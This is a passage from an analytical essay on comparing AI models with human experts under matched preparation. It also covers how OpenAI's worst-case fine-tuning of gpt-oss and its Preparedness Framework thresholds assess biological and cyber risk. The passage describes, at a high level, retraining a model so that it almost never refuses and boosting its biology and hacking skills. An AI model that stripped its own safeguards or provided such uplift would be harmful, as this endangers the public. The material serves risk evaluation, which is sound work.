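| Training for the model only | None | 40% | 66% | Model, by 26 |
| Practice for people only | 20 hours | 68% | 45% | People, by 23 |
| Equal money ($500) | 5 hours | 55% | 66% | Model, by 11 |
| Equal elapsed time (20 hours) | 20 hours | 68% | 66% | People, by 2 |

The last two rows both match people's preparation to the model's, one by cost and the other by time, but they give opposite results. A budget of $500 pays for 5 hours of human practice. Practising for 20 hours, as long as the training run takes, costs $2,000.

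Percentiles like those Burnell and colleagues propose would change even more. If people's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the trained model beats 99.5% of people who are new to the test, but only 42% of those with 20 hours of practice.

When people get the same elapsed time as the model, their practice time also depends on the developer's hardware. Suppose the developer rents twice as many chips and finishes the same run in 10 hours, still for $500. People then get 10 hours too. If each doubling of practice between 5 and 20 hours adds the same number of points, they score 61.5%, and the model is ahead again although it is no better than before.

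### Comparing two learning curves

The example follows a general rule. Suppose a training run costs x dollars, takes T hours and brings the model to score m, and a person's time costs w dollars an hour. People can then practice for x/w hours if the budgets are matched, or T hours if the time is matched.

Let t* be the number of hours people need to reach the score m. If people keep improving with practice, the model is ahead when they get less than t* hours and behind when they get more. The two rules therefore disagree exactly when t* lies between x/w and T.

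In the example, people gain 6.5 points with each doubling of practice between 5 and 20 hours. They need 11 more points to get from 55% to 66%, so

t* = 5 × 2^(11/6.5) ≈ 16 hours

This is between 5 and 20 hours, so the result reverses. A straight line between the two measured points would give nearly 18 hours, and the result would still reverse. The rule also gives a break-even wage of x/t*, or about $31 an hour. At $20 an hour, $500 would buy 25 hours of practice, and people would be ahead under both rules.

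Comparing budgets at a fixed score is often clearer than comparing scores at a fixed budget. To reach 66%, the model needs 20 hours and $500, while people need about 16 hours and $1,600. People are faster and the model is cheaper, and since both can be true, there is no reversal to explain. TasteVal's compute multiplier compares budgets in this way, and Chollet's condition that both sides reach the same level of skill suggests a similar approach. The method only works if both sides reach the chosen score and there are enough measurements to show when they did.

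The example gives the model's score only at $0 and $500, so it can't show who would be ahead with a budget of $100. If the model gained most of its 21 points in the first hour, it would lead by a wide margin at small budgets and fall behind later, as o1 did on PaperBench. Developers can easily fill in the model's curve by saving copies during training and testing each one. Measuring people's progress is harder because every test is also practice. Researchers can test a separate group at each point, which takes more participants, or retest the same people on new questions and accept some retest effect.

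Another option is to count actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, instead of money or hours. The best unit depends on what the comparison is for. An employer choosing between a model and a new hire cares about money, and someone facing a deadline cares about elapsed time. Someone who wants to know which side learns more from the same experience should count examples or attempts.

### People get tired and remember, while models can be reset and copied

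One objection is that people and AI models learn too differently for a single unit to measure preparation in both. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without the fatigue that affects people. A training run can also continue overnight.

Fatigue complicates matching by hours. Twenty hours on the clock contain only one normal working day, and after 8 hours of practice the people in the example would score about 59%, well below the model's 66%. "Equal time" can therefore mean equal working hours or equal hours on the clock, and this choice also reverses the result. Reporting both comparisons resolves the ambiguity.

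People also remember earlier tasks, so a score on one task partly reflects the tasks before it. *WorkArena++* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, tried to limit this. Only three of its 15 human participants met the same task twice, and the second version always had different details and a different style of instructions. This makes it unlikely that anyone memorised a solution, but people could still get used to the software, and the organisers acknowledge that their protocol does not directly account for learning. When several participants struggled with a confusing part of the interface, the organisers also helped by making an announcement to everyone.

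What people learn on one task and carry over to the next is a benefit, so the comparison should include it by matching the two sides over a series of tasks. Suppose there are ten similar tasks, and after 20 hours of practice on the first, people need only 5 hours on each of the others. Their practice takes 65 hours in total and costs $6,500 at $100 an hour. A model that resets after every task needs ten training runs, which cost $5,000 at $500 each. People's practice therefore costs 1.3 times as much as the model's training over all ten tasks, compared with four times as much on the first task alone.

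Comparing preparation by money favours the model when many copies can use one training run. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that the problems people face come from a particular combination of limitations, including limited communication, that most machines don't share. If 100 copies of a model use the result of one $500 training run, the training costs $5 per copy, while preparing 100 people would cost $200,000, or $2,000 each. A comparison by money should therefore state how many times the trained model will be used. Most models covered here discard their training after one answer, so the full $500 would count towards that answer.

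### A lifetime and pretraining have no common unit

Another objection is that matching the last 20 hours of preparation is pointless when earlier experience is so unequal. An adult has decades of experience with objects and other people, and a language model has read more text than anyone could in many lifetimes. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises an article by Borowski and Funke, who argue that lifelong learning makes it very difficult to compare perception fairly unless researchers can create a similar starting point for the machine.

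Nobody knows how to convert a person's background into a model's, but a comparison of preparation doesn't need that conversion if it starts when each side receives the task. People's first-run score and the model's frozen score show how much each background helped on this test, on the same percentage scale. In the example, people start at 40% and the model at 45%, and later scores show what each side gained after that.

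That answer has a weakness, because how much a learner improves depends on what it already knew. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models gained far more from task training than newer ones, probably because the newer ones had already seen similar material. A model that improves little during test-time training may therefore be a slow learner or already well prepared. Likewise, a person may improve little because they have already done many similar tests. Training until scores level off, which is the goal of train-before-test, would reduce the effect of earlier preparation, but for people that could take months.

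Matching the preparation for a task can support a conclusion about whether humans or the model do better with a given budget, each starting from their current level. The ARC and Atari researchers who wanted to measure intelligence were trying to find out which would learn faster from the same starting point, and matching preparation can't show that, whatever the budget.

### Practised experts are expensive

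The practical objection is that practised participants cost so much that researchers test very few of them. The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that the usually quoted human error rate of 5.1% came from one person, who trained on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. In 2015, researchers used that figure to announce that their model was the first to surpass human-level performance.

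The limited number of images alone makes the figure uncertain by about 1.1 points either way, and one person's score can't show how much people vary. A later study with several labellers found that only models from 2020 matched the best of them. Much of the difficulty came from the dog categories. Without them, the best labeller's error rate fell below 1.3%.

Small samples also make it easier to choose an unusually strong performer as the human baseline. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The date when machines overtook humans moved by five years when the best labeller's score was used as "human performance". That score may be the right standard for deciding whether machines have beaten the best people, but not for comparing them with people in general.

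The cost of a reliable baseline depends on how close the scores are. In the invented example, each person who practises for 20 hours costs $2,000. If the standard deviation is 10 points, researchers would need about 100 people, at a total cost of $200,000, to measure the average to within 2 points. People lead by only 2 points under equal time, so most real studies could not detect the difference. The model's 11-point lead under equal money is much easier to confirm, because six people with 5 hours of practice each would be enough, at a total cost of $3,000.

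Small studies can therefore establish large differences, but researchers should report small ones as ties. Researchers can also spread the cost by reusing a human learning curve for every later model, provided the questions stay secret. The curve goes out of date if participants may use AI tools, as they could on RE-Bench.

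## Expert-level thresholds in safety policies, and the test of a fine-tuned gpt-oss

AI companies compare models with human experts partly to judge how dangerous the models are. A model that answers laboratory questions as well as a specialist could help people who have no specialist to ask, so a company may add safeguards before releasing it. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and the version people use may be more capable than the one the company tested.

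OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 as it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues later trained on single problems. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained the model as a determined attacker might, then compared it with other models and, in biology, with experts.

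### Training for the worst case

The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical skill, good software for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They also rewarded it for solving tasks in either biology or cybersecurity.

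The researchers trained the biology version on biology questions and let it search the web. In early tests, it trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they added training in that skill. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

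After this training, the biology version answered every test question with the same weights, like a student who has taken a course in the subject. AlphaProof, by contrast, trained for days on each exam problem.

### One model, several expert scores

The table compares the retrained model with experts on four of the biology tests. It draws on the study and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

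| Test | Human reference | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Approximate expert score | 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Experts' most common answers | 80% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert | 63% | Above |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | 80th-percentile expert | 54% | Below |
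| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | Median expert | 42% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 80th-percentile expert | 36.4% | Below |

(An expert at the 80th percentile scores higher than 80% of the experts. The model card calls the 54% a consensus score, but the study gives it as the 80th percentile.)

Whether the model reached expert level on the tacit-knowledge test depends on which expert score is used. The model scored above a strong individual expert (63%) but below the 80% obtained by taking the most common expert answer to each question. Wallace and colleagues tried the equivalent for the model, sampling several answers and submitting the most frequent one, but this did not improve its score.

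On the long-form test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model passed the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Much of the knowledge was therefore already in the model or on the web, and the training made it available. On ARC, by contrast, training on each puzzle helped the model solve puzzles it had tried and failed to solve.

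The expert scores are also imprecise, because only 12 people set the baseline for TroubleshootingBench. If they were a random sample of such experts, a 91% confidence interval for the 80th percentile would run from the sixth-best score to the best.

### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that even the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's High level in either field. OpenAI had already placed its o3 model below that level. The retrained model scored lower than o3 on three of the four tests in the table and one point higher on the tacit-knowledge test.

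Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models came close, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what an attacker could already download. They did not retrain the rival models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them. They caution that judging each release only against existing models could allow a series of small increases in capability to reach a dangerous level.

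Outside reviewers saw a draft and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. The changes included more practice on protocol errors, a new test based on unpublished protocols and a clearer description of the expert baselines.

In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three points below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Many of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues had no measured human baseline, only their expectation that a professional could break into all five networks and solve most of the challenges.

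An attacker can also try again after failing. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted the formula

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that a single try succeeds and k is the number of tries. If the tries are independent, α is 1. If later tries tend to repeat earlier mistakes, α is lower. With p = 0.2, for instance, reaching 75% takes seven independent tries but 39 tries when α = 0.5. For the professional challenges, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach 75%. They consider that many tries feasible for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but a deterrent for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

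### Training on a field or on one problem

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training data were limited and their tools simple. They also trained the model only on whole fields, not on single problems as Yuksekgonul and colleagues later did. Each single-problem run cost about $500, so a million dollars would pay for 2,000.

That method needs a program that scores every attempt, and no such program exists for most questions about failed laboratory experiments. Training toward the model's own majority answer, as in *TTRL*, doesn't look promising either, because majority voting didn't help on the tacit-knowledge test. This objection therefore doesn't seem to weaken the worst-case estimate for biology much.

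It is less safe for cybersecurity, where a program can often check whether an attempt worked. But a model learns little from a pass-or-fail signal if nearly all its attempts fail, as they did on the simulated networks. Training on single problems would probably have helped most with challenges that gpt-oss could already solve occasionally.

### Who the thresholds refer to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability in each of three areas. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In shortened form, the definitions are:

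| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
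| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold compared with 2024 for several months |

Only the self-improvement thresholds compare a model's ability with a professional engineer's, and they don't specify how many hours the engineer works or how well the engineer knows the project. The biology thresholds mention experts only as people the model might help, and the cybersecurity thresholds describe tasks.

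Expert scores come into the framework through its tests. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and can ask for more. Under the framework, matching experts on a test is therefore a warning sign rather than a definition of danger.

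Under OpenAI's framework, testers should also adapt the model to approximate what an attacker could get out of it. They should use the strongest settings, the best available software and a version that hardly ever refuses. How much they should adapt the model depends on the access attackers will have. For example, they might fine-tune a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways to use it.

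OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's assessments of GPT-6 Astra in September still used the thresholds in the table.

Other safety policies set similar thresholds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that in 2025 Anthropic, like OpenAI, regarded a system as high risk if it could automate a junior AI researcher's work or help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's policy has an alert threshold for automated AI research. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also a key part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets that code and a Californian law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

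### GPT-6 Astra and the same experts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses expert scores as indicative thresholds in four biology tests. OpenAI had used versions of all four to test gpt-oss.

| Test | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 80th percentile (estimated) of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
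| ProtocolQA | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution. On the tacit-knowledge test, this adjustment adds 16 correct answers out of 60 questions and moves Astra from well below the threshold to well above it.

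Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit on Astra's score, since it would surely have got some of those questions wrong. Retraining the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, allows a more direct measure of its ability. OpenAI used a version of Astra without refusals for some tests of the Critical level.

Astra, one of the most capable models of 2026, has an unadjusted score on ProtocolQA that is almost the same as the median expert's 42%. On another laboratory test it scores well above the 80th percentile of the scientists, so a single comparison with "experts" can't summarize its biological expertise.

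OpenAI warns that fine-tuning, better prompts or longer runs could raise Astra's scores. Astra already passed the thresholds on three of the four tests, so higher scores could change the result only on ProtocolQA. It would need about nine more points to pass that test, even with refusals counted as correct.

### What reports leave out about the experts

None of these thresholds comes with a full account of how the experts took the test. Wallace and colleagues report how many experts took TroubleshootingBench and that they had a PhD in a relevant field and at least a year of laboratory experience, but don't say how long the experts had, what they could look up or how they were paid. The 36.4% could be what strong scientists score with a few minutes per question or after an afternoon of reading.

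*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard introduced earlier, requires this information. To meet the minimum requirement for test conditions, a developer must state how much time people had and what resources they could use, such as the internet. For full credit, the developer must also report the incentives and how long people actually spent on a typical question. Developers must disclose these details even if someone else collected the baseline.

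Under the standard, developers should also mention any fine-tuning done for the test, and full credit requires a description of the training data. However, the standard grades how well the test is reported, not how well it was designed. Experts who had two minutes per question would make a poor baseline, but a report that disclosed the time limit could still earn full marks.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. For the best-documented test in each report, the developers at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No report fully described how its developers drew out the model's abilities.

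Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and close to them on the other three. They point out that the virology comparison is uneven, because the experts had to pick every correct statement while Gemini had to pick a single answer.

That difference in format can also hide progress. o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single answer, but o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when they had to select all the correct statements. Experts average 22% on the harder select-all version, so comparing their score with o3's 59% on the single-answer version would raise o3's apparent lead from 22 points to 37.

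### Does a fair comparison matter for risk?

One view is that fairness doesn't matter when assessing danger, only what a person can obtain and at what cost. Someone planning an attack doesn't care whether a model could give the answer at release or only after a night of training. OpenAI's rule about fine-tuning open-weight models follows this reasoning.

The argument is convincing for the model's side of the comparison. The human participants' lack of practice time is no reason to limit the model's preparation in a safety test. Lowering the model's score to account for extra preparation would make the test useless as a warning, because attackers would use that preparation anyway.

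But the human side of the comparison still matters, because the expert score sets the threshold for the warning. Suppose the TroubleshootingBench experts had scored 36% in an hour and would have scored 55% (an invented figure) with a day to look things up. A model that scores 48% would exceed the first threshold but not the second, although it is equally dangerous in both cases. As in the worked example of matched preparation, the choice of human conditions reverses the result.

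*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a baseline from people who had too little time or motivation can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A company might accept that error because a low threshold gives an earlier warning. The earlier warning is a good reason to use a first-run baseline for safety, provided nobody later cites the result as proof that the model is as good as an expert.

The opposing view is that beating experts on unfamiliar questions doesn't show that a model can do their job. Scientists in a laboratory can inspect the equipment, repeat a step and ask a colleague, and they know the history of their own experiments. A written question removes most of these advantages. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, assessed pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These versions exceeded all the expert scores on its question-and-answer tests, but the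 results were less conclusive on tasks that required the model to act.

This objection is correct, but it matters more for some thresholds than for others. A model, like a manual, can give a novice useful help without being able to replace a scientist. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires only help, so a model could reach it and still be a poor substitute for an expert. The High threshold for self-improvement requires the model to be worth as much as an engineer. Beating experts who had eight hours on an unfamiliar task, as on RE-Bench, doesn't show how the model compares with an engineer who has worked on the same project for a year.

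Wallace and colleagues note that a low score on their cybersecurity tests strongly suggests that a model lacks skills necessary for High, while a high score doesn't guarantee that it has reached High. How much a low score shows depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. If a frozen model fails and nobody has tried to adapt it, an attacker with its weights might still succeed by adapting it.

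### A threshold passed only after training

Suppose a model scores 30% on TroubleshootingBench as released and 45% after further training, and the threshold is 36.4%. Which score should count depends on who can do the training and whether they can share the result.

If the weights are public and the training covers a whole field, 45% is the relevant score. The training may cost a million dollars and require experts, but only one group has to do it and publish the new weights for a novice to be able to download them. People have already published versions of several open models with the refusals removed.

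If the company keeps the weights and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, 30% is a better guide to what users can get from it. The higher score would matter if someone stole the weights or the company began offering fine-tuning. The framework lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as changes that can require a new assessment.

In a third situation, the model is trained separately on every question. Sharing the weights would then help others very little, since they would have different questions. Each user would need the equipment, the skill to run the training and some way to score the practice attempts. Wallace and colleagues note that even preparing some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. If a model passes the threshold only with this kind of training, that is weak evidence that it would help novices, but stronger evidence that it would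 help a well-funded team of specialists, whom the Critical threshold for biology covers.

Test-time training would also require testers to assess the training procedure along with the model, and to give that procedure a budget that a plausible attacker could afford. The framework assumes that OpenAI can test a model once and then release it, and it ordinarily requires no extra measures for fine-tuned versions of a model below High unless there is reason to expect a big improvement. If a system produces new weights for every question, nobody can test each version before it answers.

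### Both scores and their costs

The easiest improvement is to report the model's score before and after adaptation, the cost of the training, and the time and tools the experts had. OpenAI's gpt-oss study already reports most of this for the model. Adding the experts' time and tools would take a few sentences, if someone recorded them.

This would let readers see when a disagreement about "expert level" is about the choice of baseline, as with the 63% and 80% scores on the tacit-knowledge test. A company would still have to decide which score to act on.

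### Tasks instead of experts

A threshold can also specify a task without requiring a human baseline, such as the time a specialist would take. OpenAI used such a threshold when it judged Astra to be its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

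A threshold based on a fixed task can apply equally to frozen and adapted models, because a working attack is equally dangerous whichever model wrote it. Success is hard to dispute, but failure is harder to interpret because a model that finds nothing in a day might find something in a month. The threshold therefore still needs a stated budget.

Applying the Critical threshold also takes judgement, because it requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and two products may not count as many. Benchmarks that stand in for the real task can also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on one test of exploiting known flaws. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

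### New baselines

OpenAI is considering retiring two of Astra's four biology tests because models may be near the highest scores the tests can measure. Replacing them with harder questions would require new, expensive expert baselines.

For some tests, a human baseline makes little sense. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level, the model receives 5,000 labelled examples of variants of a virus used in gene therapy and must predict how well 1,100 other variants will assemble. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true rankings. No expert could do this by eye, so OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.600 on the advice of experts. A simple method based on an existing protein model scores 0.288.

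In that test, Astra can also write and run programs, so it could train a small, separate predictor on the 5,000 examples while its own weights stay fixed. A rule that allowed only frozen models would therefore not prevent training on the task here.

Another way to keep a baseline stable is to tie it to a particular year. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, and its research assistance with the output of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024, so the baseline doesn't rise as people come to rely on AI. But these conditions become harder to recreate each year, because researchers can take AI away from participants for a day but can't remove what they have already learned from it.

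### Trials with and without AI

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps novices. The most direct way to measure this is to give the model to some novices and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

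The result contrasts with written tests from the same period. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that every model it tested on virology troubleshooting scored higher than the average expert. Good answers evidently don't make a beginner competent in the laboratory. The beginner still has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry out the work by hand.

However, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a useful effect. If the trial had two equal groups and about half of each completed a given task, the difference would have to be about 16 percentage points to be significant. A smaller improvement could still matter if many people had access to the model. The trial is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

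Trials avoid many of the problems with expert baselines. Both groups consist of the same kind of people, with the same time and the same laboratory, so nobody has to decide how much human practice equals a training run. Trials are slower, however, because recruiting and training people takes far longer than running an automated test, and companies release new models every few weeks. OpenAI uses both methods together. For now it treats Astra as High based on test scores, but it says that further laboratory trials may change that conclusion.

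The organisers of a trial would still have to choose between a frozen and an adapted model. If they gave novices a model that specialists had already trained for the field, they would measure the risk after someone shares such a model online. They could instead give novices the released weights and a computing budget to measure what novices can achieve without specialists' help, but many might never get the training to work.
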